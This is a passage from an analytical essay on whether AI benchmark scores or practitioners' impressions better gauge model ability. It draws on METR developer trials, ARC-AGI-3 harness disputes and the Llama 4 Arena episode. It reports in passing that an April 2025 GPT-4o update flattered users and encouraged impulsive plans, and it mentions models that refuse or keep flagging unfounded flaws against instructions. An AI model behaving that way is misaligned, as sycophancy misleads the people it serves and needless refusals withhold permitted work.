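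Interviewees' trust in a good score depended on their work. In academic research, a higher score could be the goal in itself. People who built products or advised on policy had to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and they could not learn that from its lead over another model. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health. Many interviewees were building their own tests for this reason. Hardy and colleagues compare choosing a model to hiring, where experience with the job's tasks matters more than a broad trait such as intelligence.

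In *The Trust Paradox*, a newer and smaller study of the same question, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves. One described a leaderboard's ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space". The study's main finding is that all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough guides. This is hard to reconcile with its own counts, because five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, and only three had used one to narrow their choice.

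The eight researchers agreed more about what leaderboards leave out. Seven wanted to see cost. Other suggestions were the delay before an answer, conciseness and output style, and none of the suggestions concerned making the tests harder.

The product builders in *Results-Actionability Gap* behaved similarly. Twelve of the 19 began with informal checks, and several consulted leaderboards only to narrow the search. All of this evidence comes from small groups of people describing their own habits. But if people use scores to make a shortlist, the models they try seriously are mostly ones that scored well. Those models probably differ less in ability than models in general do, so the final choice will depend more on manner, speed and price. Practitioners could then report that scores don't help them choose a model, even though they had already used scores to rule out the worst candidates.

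### Separating ability from fit

I use "ability" to mean what a model can do when somebody states the task clearly and supplies what it needs. "Fit" is how well the model's habits, price and surrounding software suit a particular user.

 

A simple check that helps to tell poor fit from a lack of ability is whether the problem disappears when the user asks for what they want. GPT-5.1's terse answers to the beginner were a problem of fit, because asking for explanations mostly fixed them. If the model had been unable to explain its code even when asked, the problem would have been a lack of ability.

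A capability score should include correctness, but users and developers may disagree about what is correct. A participant in *Results-Actionability Gap* described watching people try a voice system that did something only roughly related to their request. The engineers called it a bug, while the user was delighted and thought the system had done exactly the right thing. Benchmark designers settle such cases by writing down the requirements beforehand.

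Following instructions belongs there too, at least if the score is meant to measure programming for other people. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added instructions that a program can check to existing coding problems, such as a maximum line length or a required format for comments. The best of 31 models satisfied all five instructions in a single attempt on only 47% of everyday programming tasks. The instructions also affected whether the code worked. Without them, OpenAI's o4 mini solved 52.3% of these tasks and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus solved 51.1%. With five instructions, the reported changes put o4 mini at about 47% and Claude 4 Opus at about 52%. A developer with strict house rules could therefore correctly judge that the model with the lower score without instructions is better at producing working code.

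Zhong and colleagues also compared their results with more than 800,000 votes on coding answers at LMArena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. A mixture of correctness and instruction-following matched the votes better than either did alone, but this is weak evidence because they chose the mixture that matched best, which could not have done worse than either part. The results for each measure alone are stronger evidence. Instruction-following matched the ranking from the votes better than correctness did on everyday programming tasks, while the opposite was true of contest problems, so even among programmers, what people reward seems to depend on the task.

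A general capability score should exclude a model's default style, because users disagree about how much detail is helpful. But a test of writing or teaching should include the ability to write in a requested style, just as Messick counted communication as part of some mathematical abilities and not others.

Speed and price are not abilities in this sense. A model does not get better at programming when the company halves its price. But a leaderboard should show both beside the score, because a model that costs ten times as much and scores two points higher is a poor choice for many buyers. Speed is part of the ability only when the task has a deadline, as in live translation.

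Refusals are harder to classify. If a security tester asks for code that exploits a flaw and the model refuses, the tester gets nothing, just as if the model were unable to write it. A test of what the model will do for a customer should count the refusal as a failure, but a test of what it is able to do should record it separately, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the skill. Counting it as a wrong answer would especially mislead someone who wants to know how much the model could help an attacker who found a way around the refusal.

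A benchmark score should mostly exclude how well a model fits a practitioner's own tools. A model may be awkward to use only because a particular editor passes it the wrong files, and a new version of the editor could fix that. But learning to use an unfamiliar tool from its instructions is an ability, and a benchmark can test it by giving every model the same tool.

### Is usefulness the capability that matters?

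A practitioner may object that these distinctions are irrelevant because people pay for finished work, not for what a model could do under ideal conditions. On this view, usefulness is the capability that matters, and a benchmark is bad if it doesn't track usefulness.

For somebody choosing a model, much of this is right. They should test candidates on their own tasks, and a bad fit is a good reason to reject a model with an excellent score. The reply is also a good objection when companies present scores as evidence of what customers will experience. If a company says a higher score means a more useful assistant, complaints about tone or needless refusals count against that claim.

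A model's usefulness depends on who is using it. On the original prompts in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, a population split evenly between beginners and advanced developers would prefer GPT-5.1 in 47% of comparisons. With nine beginners for every advanced developer, the figure would be about 12%, even though neither model had changed. A single usefulness score would therefore depend as much on who the users are as on what the model can do, so one user's disappointment could not show that the score was wrong for everyone else.

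A single combined score would also hide the reason for a change, which a buyer most needs to know. If the score fell, the cause might be worse code, a higher price or wordier answers, and a buyer would respond differently to each. One interviewee in the study by Hardy and colleagues tested models inside a company. He said his team rarely reported just one number, because one often rose while another fell. His developers wanted a single number to improve, and he told them there was none. A test of usefulness for a named group, such as beginners learning Python, avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't rank models for everybody.

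The reply is most convincing when a clear request doesn't fix the problem. Valentine's models, for example, kept flagging merely possible flaws after his company told them not to. That is a fair complaint about their ability to follow instructions, not just a matter of taste, and a benchmark that claims to measure security work as a whole should reflect it.

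## How accurate practitioners' impressions are

Practitioners may misjudge an AI's ability even when it is the same ability a benchmark is meant to test, which would undermine the first premise of the argument from experience. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that compared programmers' beliefs about AI with how long their work took.

### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, ran between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who on average had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug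 fixes, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the programming tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The coin toss matters because people otherwise choose when to use AI. If they used it only for easy tasks, those tasks would take less time whether or not AI helped.

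The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end contradicts what the developers believed. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers a 38% reduction.

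These developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also reported the actual times themselves, task by task, while screen recordings let the researchers check what they were doing. They reported longer hours on the tasks with AI, yet concluded that AI had made them faster.

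One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice. A programmer who finishes in two hours with AI can see right away whether the code works, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Time may also seem to pass faster when work is easier, though the trial did not test that explanation. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful. The recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

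The trial measured how well developers judged their own speed, not how well they ranked models. To say "AI saves me a fifth of my time", a developer has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which is harder than seeing that one model fixed a bug and another didn't. A bias that is the same for every model would also cancel out in a comparison between models, but the trial cannot show whether the bias is the same. It does show that people with years of expertise and many hours of using a tool can still misjudge its effect on their work.

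The developers also overestimated AI, whereas Valentine and most of Astra's users were disappointed by it. If the disappointed users shared the developers' bias, the models would be even less useful to them than they say.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, built a very basic web server in 56% less time than programmers without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that they guessed their productivity had risen by only about 35%. In both trials people guessed a moderate gain, although one trial measured a loss and the other a very large gain. Perhaps people tend to guess a moderate gain whatever the actual effect, but two trials are too few to establish a pattern.

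*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) covers a wider set of 27 papers on AI coding assistants and productivity. In these papers, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of the results based on objective measures. Some of this gap may come from how the survey questions were worded, because a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it has not changed or that it has fallen. The perceived and objective results also cover somewhat different outcomes, so the gap is not a direct estimate of how much developers exaggerate.

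In the same review, five of the eight results on developers' opinions of the tools themselves were negative, mostly because the tools gave inaccurate answers. A developer can apparently feel more productive with a model and still have a low opinion of it, so we cannot infer one impression from the other.

### METR's second trial and its survey

METR (2026) reported in February that it had repeated the experiment with newer tools. The second trial began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The table shows the estimated effect of AI on the time a task took.

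| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. For the returning developers, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 82 with it. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread, because a negative speedup is literally a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects overstated claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Both of the new intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect.

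METR itself did not trust the data, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that he expected to take two hours with AI and twenty without. If such expectations were even roughly right, the trial left out the tasks on which AI helped most, and its estimates understate the benefit. Some developers also now ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

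METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. It bases this partly on conversations with the participants, but its first trial had found that kind of impression to be wrong. Their refusal to work without AI is better evidence than what they said, because it cost them money. But it shows only that they preferred to work with AI, perhaps because the work is easier. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

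The belief that AI saves time was therefore wrong for one group of developers in early 2025 and is probably right for many developers now. Many developers held it in both periods, so their belief alone could not have shown when it became true.

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The two can differ. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project did not need the display. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI.

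METR gave several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates, though they may instead do different work. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two questions should have produced matching answers but did not. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to.

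The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different people and different quantities. METR knew of no field experiment apart from its first trial that had also surveyed its participants about the quantity it measured, which is why so much of the evidence on this question comes from that trial's 16 developers.

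None of this tests whether people can tell a better model from a worse one, but a newer study design could. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. If people in such a trial also rated the model they had used, researchers could compare the ratings with the results. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the same developers with and without Fable 5, but it recorded their finished work, not their opinions.

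### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in favor of impressions is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update passed the company's checks. Before a release, OpenAI runs automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding and conversation, and lets a small number of users try the new model. It also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks". The automatic evaluations looked good, and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the staff said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because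 of that feeling alone. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers were right that something was wrong, and OpenAI now says it will block a launch based on such judgements even when the metrics look good. But the testers had not identified the problem. None had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

The fault was also in the model's behavior more than in its capability. A model can flatter its users and still solve as many mathematics problems as before. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the testers noticed a problem that nobody had measured, rather than showing that a capability score was wrong. The case therefore supports using impressions alongside benchmarks, but gives little reason to let them overrule a benchmark on the ability it measures.

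Users and experts also had different impressions of OpenAI's update. The users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks can favor agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. The experts had more experience of earlier models and a written description of how the model should behave, and they were looking for faults. It would have been a mistake here to simply trust the people who use the model, because most of them were ordinary users.

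The cases we hear about are also the ones in which the alarm turned out to be justified, as in OpenAI's account and the cases where users detected faults in a deployed service. To know how far to trust the testers, we would also need to know how often they feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong. Such false alarms may be common. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, commented on OpenAI's case that weird models are common during development, that it can be very hard to say what is off about them, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

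### Expectation, charm, novelty and copying

People's expectations influence what they notice. The developers in METR's first trial seem to have reported roughly what they had expected to find. They forecast that AI would reduce their completion time by 24% and estimated afterwards that it had reduced it by 20%, even though their own hours suggested that it had slowed them down.

A famous name also creates expectations. Most violinists believe that instruments by Stradivari sound better than new ones. In *Player Preferences among New and Old Violins* (2012), Fritz, Curtin and colleagues asked 21 experienced violinists to compare new and old violins without knowing which was which. The players' favorite was new, their least favorite was a Stradivari, and most could not tell whether the one they liked best was old or new. Knowing that an answer came from the top-ranked model can influence a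 person's judgment in the same way. A blind comparison, which hides the models' names from the judge, removes this influence, but people who choose a model for their own work nearly always know which one they are using.

High scores also raise expectations, so a model can disappoint people even when it is the best they have used. Suppose a company announces a record score, and a programmer expects the new model to finish a whole project alone. If it finishes half, the programmer may call it a failure, even though the previous model finished only a quarter. To learn whether the new model is better, we would have to ask the programmer to compare it with the previous one.

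A pleasant personality is harder to deal with, because hiding the model's name does not hide its manner. The users who liked the sycophantic update may have made the mistake Ruthenis suspected and taken a pleasant manner for intelligence. Some may simply have enjoyed its answers, but a company would be wrong to count their approval as evidence of ability.

Novelty can make impressions of a model too favorable or too harsh. People often try a new model first on tasks the old one couldn't do, so a single success impresses them, and they discover the new model's own weaknesses only later. Others reuse prompts they refined over months for the old model, and blame the new one when these work badly. Matt Shumer's verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra came eight minutes after its release, so it can hardly have reflected more than a few attempts.

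Finally, people read each other's verdicts. If a well-known user calls a model unusable and a thousand people repeat it, the claim still rests on one person's experience. People who try the model afterwards may look for the fault they read about. Valentine's account is better in one respect, because the other founders reported on their own work. But they know one another through the same start-up program and may have discussed the models before he asked.

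### Why ten tasks are too few

Chance alone can mislead a user who has no biases and marks every answer correctly. Suppose one model succeeds on 70% of the tasks in the user's job and another on 60%. If the user tries each model on ten tasks, and every result is independent of the others, the weaker model will solve more tasks than the stronger one about 24% of the time.

The chance that the weaker model solves exactly k of its ten tasks is

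C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of ten. We multiply this by the chance that the stronger model solves fewer than k, and add up the results for every k from 1 to 10. For example, the weaker model solves exactly seven with a probability of 21.5%, and the stronger one solves six or fewer with a probability of 35.0%. Together these happen 7.5% of the time. The full sum is 23.9%.

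The weaker model comes out ahead in nearly a quarter of such trials, the two tie in 16.6%, and the stronger model comes out ahead in only 59.5%. If the user tried each model on about 100 tasks, the chance of the weaker one coming out ahead would fall to about 6%. On a benchmark of 500 such tasks, it would be less than one in a thousand.

If a thousand people each ran the ten-task trial, about 239 would find the weaker model better, while about 595 would find the stronger model better, as the scores had led them to expect. The 239 would be reporting honestly, and if their results surprised them, they might be more likely to post about them than the 595. Someone reading the forum could easily conclude that users had refuted the benchmark.

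Yet the thousand people's combined results are more informative than the forum. About 71% of those who saw any difference favored the stronger model, so a count of everyone's results would almost certainly rank the models correctly. This works only if the results are independent and the count includes people who had nothing surprising to report.

### How noise hides agreement

Noise of this kind also makes scores and impressions appear less closely related than they are. Suppose the ability that a benchmark measures and the ability that users care about have a true correlation of 0.8 across many models. Researchers cannot observe either of them without error. A formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman gives the correlation they should expect to find:

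observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of impressions)

If the true correlation between benchmark scores and practitioners' impressions is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 respectively, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The difference is large. A correlation of 0.8 means that the two share 64% of their variance, while 0.48 means they share only 23%. If both sets of measurements follow a bell curve, they would put two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 20% of the time at a correlation of 0.8, and about 34% of the time at 0.48. Most of the drop comes from the impressions, though somebody who found the 0.48 might decide that the benchmark was mediocre. If the impressions were perfectly reliable and the scores stayed as they were, the expected correlation would be 0.76.

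The figure of 0.4 is an assumption for the example. It is not absurdly low, since a user may have tried a model on just ten tasks, and even the maintainers of software projects can disagree about whether to accept a piece of code. But a defender of a benchmark cannot explain a low correlation by assuming that impressions are this unreliable. Someone has to measure their reliability, for instance by asking the same people to judge the same models again on new tasks.

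Averaging many people's impressions makes them more accurate. If ten people's errors are independent, the reliability of their average is (10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 0.87, and the expected correlation with the scores rises from 0.48 to about 0.71. But if all ten watched the same video review before trying the models, they may share an error that averaging won't remove. They will also agree with one another more, so their impressions will look more reliable than they are.

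### Expert judgement and mechanical rules

Psychologists have been comparing experienced people's judgement with fixed rules for much longer. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, who wrote the paper on construct validity with Cronbach a year later, reviewed about twenty such studies. They covered predictions such as whether prisoners would reoffend on parole or how well students would do at college. The experts combined what they knew in their heads, while the rules used a mechanical method, such as adding up a few facts about the person with fixed weights. In nearly every study, the rule was at least as accurate as the experts.

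Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, mostly supported his conclusion. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found a larger difference for hiring. Combining information about applicants by rule predicted job performance more than 50% better than combining it by judgement, even when the judges knew the job and the organization well.

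The rules in these studies were meant to predict a particular outcome, such as reoffending, and researchers checked both the rules and the experts against it. An AI benchmark score counts a model's successes on tasks other than the practitioner's. Unless somebody has shown that the score predicts how well a model does a particular job, the success of the rules over Meehl's experts is not a good reason to trust the benchmark over a practitioner's impression.

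Practitioners also have an advantage over many of those experts because they have already seen some of the work they are judging. A psychologist who reads a prisoner's file has to predict what the prisoner will do years later, while a programmer has watched the model work on the project in question. The programmer may still judge that work badly, for all the reasons above.

Meehl allowed one kind of exception to his preference for rules. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Practitioners sometimes have such knowledge. If a model cannot open the file format that a company uses for all its documents, its excellent score in document analysis is irrelevant there. However, Dawes, Faust and Meehl noted in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to overrule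 a formula tend to do so too often, and end up less accurate than if they had followed it.

Practitioners can still take some useful advice from this research, because its criticism is mostly of how experts combine information, not of what they observe. Many successful rules use experts' ratings as input. A programmer can do something similar by deciding in advance what counts as success, recording whether each answer succeeded, and counting the successes at the end. It is better if the programmer doesn't know which model produced each answer. This method still uses the programmer's knowledge of the job and replaces only the overall impression with a count.

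## Whether the model that was scored is the model people use

A programmer who carefully counts a model's successes at work can get a result that conflicts with an accurate benchmark score, because the programmer and the people who ran the benchmark may have tested different setups under the same model name. The people who ran the benchmark chose a version of the model, a harness, a reasoning budget (how much the model may compute before it answers) and a number of attempts. The programmer used an app, where somebody else had made these choices. If the choices differ, the impression and the score can both be right, and the third premise of the argument from experience is false.

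### What a score belongs to

Most obviously, the scored model and the released model may be different versions. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, reports a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize later measured 53% for the released model at its medium setting. Somebody who chose the released o3 because of the 87.5% score and found it worse at puzzles than expected would have been right, but the score was still correct for the version tested, which customers could not get.

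The reasoning budget can matter as much as the version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model at six levels of reasoning effort. With the organization's standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. An app that defaults to low effort to save time or money gives its customers something quite different from the model that earned the headline score.

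The number of attempts a benchmark allows is easier to overlook. Suppose a model solves each task 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. It would score about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) on a benchmark that gives credit for any success in five attempts, while a user who takes the first answer would get a good one 60% of the time. The gain from extra attempts is usually smaller in practice, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

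A single score can also reflect both repeated attempts and a special harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 played first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Claude Fable 5 played that game too, and the higher score counted. This setup scored 98.98% without any change to either model. That is a real achievement for the whole setup, but a customer who sends one request to Opus 4.8 gets one attempt from one of the two models, without the harness.

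### One model, 100% and 70.3%

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, is an unusually clear example. At each step, the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number taken by a typical person who completed that level. A score of 100% means that the model completed every level in no more actions than that person, so a score of 70.3% does not mean that it finished 70.3% of the games.

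In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% on the same benchmark with its Standard harness. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the two harnesses are for answering different questions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep notes of its choosing. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features built by the model's developer.

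OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. Its models reason in private messages before they act. The official harness discarded those messages after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A person under the same conditions would have to work out the game again before each move.

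OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning between actions, and it replaced the dropped history with a summary, which it calls compaction. On the public games, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The same model had completed Pokémon FireRed, so its official score of 7.8% on the non-public games would reasonably have puzzled anyone who had watched it play. Unlike in Valentine's case, the model looked better in use than on the test.

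The harness can also change which model ranks first. The table compares three models released in October and November 2026, using scores from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, for all but Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score. That score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that does not identify the harness used for each score. It is presumably an adapter score, because the list's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

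| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points in the first column and trails it by two in the second. Gemini 4 Argon is 31 points behind Fable with the standard harness, but the two are almost level with the adapter. Two people who disagree about whether Fable or Astra is better at these games could both be right about their own setups.

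ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small gaps in the second column may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the columns. When ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort, every score with the adapter was above 96% and none with the standard harness was above 63%. More effort raised scores a great deal with the standard harness, where the model kept losing its reasoning, but made almost no difference with the adapter.

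Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% it scored using the adapter, while the official score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 7.8%, from a harness without those memory features. It is fairer to compare Sol's 7.8% with the 62.7% Astra scored using the standard harness. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, because although the harness accounts for the last 37 points, 62.7% is still eight times Sol's score.

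### Which setup is the realistic one?

OpenAI defends the adapted setup by arguing that it resembles what customers use. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex both keep the model's reasoning and summarize long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. Removing these features tests the model under conditions that few of its users will encounter. The settings also were not designed for ARC-AGI-3 and contain no hints about its games.

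Some harnesses include help with particular games. The Decoder reports that in a test ARC Prize ran with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew, but 0% on one they didn't. Much of the 97.1% was evidently due to the makers' knowledge of the game. Letting a model keep its own reasoning is different, because the model still has to work out a new game by itself.

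ARC Prize has two arguments for the standard harness. The first is that it is fairer, because if each company's model plays with that company's own memory system, a difference in scores may come from the memory system. The second is that the benchmark is meant to measure how far AI is from general intelligence, and ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with plain notes. OpenAI's memory features also preserve reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so outsiders cannot fully check how the model reached its answers.

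Testing every model through the same interface is not necessarily fair, because the interface can suit one model better than another. The results may then fail to show which model is most capable. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features the newer one has. If it did, the shared test conditions were partly determined by what that interface happened to support.

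Which of the two setups is more realistic depends on who is using the model. For a customer of ChatGPT or Codex, it is the adapted setup. A company that reaches the model through its own software and discards the reasoning after each step, perhaps without knowing it, would experience something closer to the standard harness, though OpenAI advised developers to turn the two settings on.

Neither setup tests the model on realistic work. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The Brazilian site TecStudio ran the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), or "GPT-6.2 Astra gets 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out faults." The score and the complaints can both be accurate. In Mowshowitz's account, the most common complaint was that Astra fails to work out what the user wants, and ARC-AGI-3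 doesn't test that, whichever score is used, 100% or 70.3%.

### Prompts written for another model

A user's prompts are part of the setup too. One reply to Valentine is that his company may have tested new models with prompts that suited old ones. Between the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and his post, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Its guidance for prompting them differed from what programmers had learned with earlier models, advising developers to keep prompts simple, state the goal precisely, and not tell the model to think step by step, since it already did so. A scanner whose prompts lead the model through an analysis one step at a time could get worse results from such a model.

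If that happened, the models had improved, as the benchmarks indicated, even though Valentine was right that swapping them in barely improved his product. It would be a mistake to conclude that the models could not have done better work for him.

The reply is plausible but incomplete. Valentine's team worked on its prompts for a living, and he did not say how much it had rewritten them for each model. The reply also does not explain the small gain from Claude 3.6, which was not a reasoning model and came from the same family as the model the prompts already suited. Founders in other industries, with other prompts, had told him the same thing, though they may all have reused old prompts. To find out, a company would have to give the old and new models the same tasks, spend equal effort on prompts for each, and see whether the new model's advantage grows.

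More recently, the blogger jmduke tried GPT-6 Astra on some current problems and wrote that its failures were generally due to "lack of context and agency, not lack of horsepower". This is one person's diagnosis after an informal trial, but it suggests checking whether the model succeeds once it has the missing file or permission.

### A leaderboard made of votes

LMArena, called Chatbot Arena until 2025, avoids some of these problems by letting users write the tasks. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the comparison is blind, although a charming tone can still sway voters.

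The Arena turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations do with games. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against an equally rated model and about 64% against one rated 100 points lower. The ratings therefore measure how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, on the prompts that visitors happen to write. Although the judges are users, the leaderboard disagreed with users' impressions in April 2025, when the model that had earned the votes was not the one that users could download.

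On 5 April, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and announced an Arena rating of 1417. That put Maverick second overall, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of every other open model. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which a chart note in the announcement described as optimized for conversation. This version was listed on the Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Meta had not released it.

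People who ran the downloadable model soon reported that it was mediocre, particularly at programming. The coding benchmark that accompanies the programming tool Aider supported the complaints about programming, as the model solved only about 16% of the problems. Other people compared the two versions and found that the one on the Arena wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable one was much more restrained.

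Some people accused Meta of training the model on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied this and attributed the uneven quality to "needing to stabilize implementations", meaning that the companies hosting the new model had not yet set it up properly. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with all sorts of custom variants, and that the one on the Arena was optimized for chat.

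The Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please voters. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could read the answers and votes, and said that style and tone had been an important factor. When it adjusted statistically for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The Arena then added the released model, which ranked about 32nd.

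Users who thought Maverick did not deserve second place were therefore right about the model they had. The votes for the experimental version were also genuine, but Meta's announcement used that version's rating to promote the one people would use. Once the Arena ranked the version people used, the result matched their impressions quite well. This episode is a strong reason not to trust launch announcements, but a much weaker reason to object to ranking models by votes.

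### Picking the best of many variants

A company can gain an advantage on the Arena even if it releases exactly the version it submitted. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased variants there and published only the scores they liked. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the months before Llama 4. Meta may have used these tests legitimately, to find a better model, but choosing the highest score also favors variants that scored well by luck.

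Suppose a company submits ten variants that are all equally good. Each score equals the true value plus an error, and the errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is one standard error. The company publishes the highest score. The chance that all ten errors fall below some value z is the chance that one does, multiplied by itself ten times:

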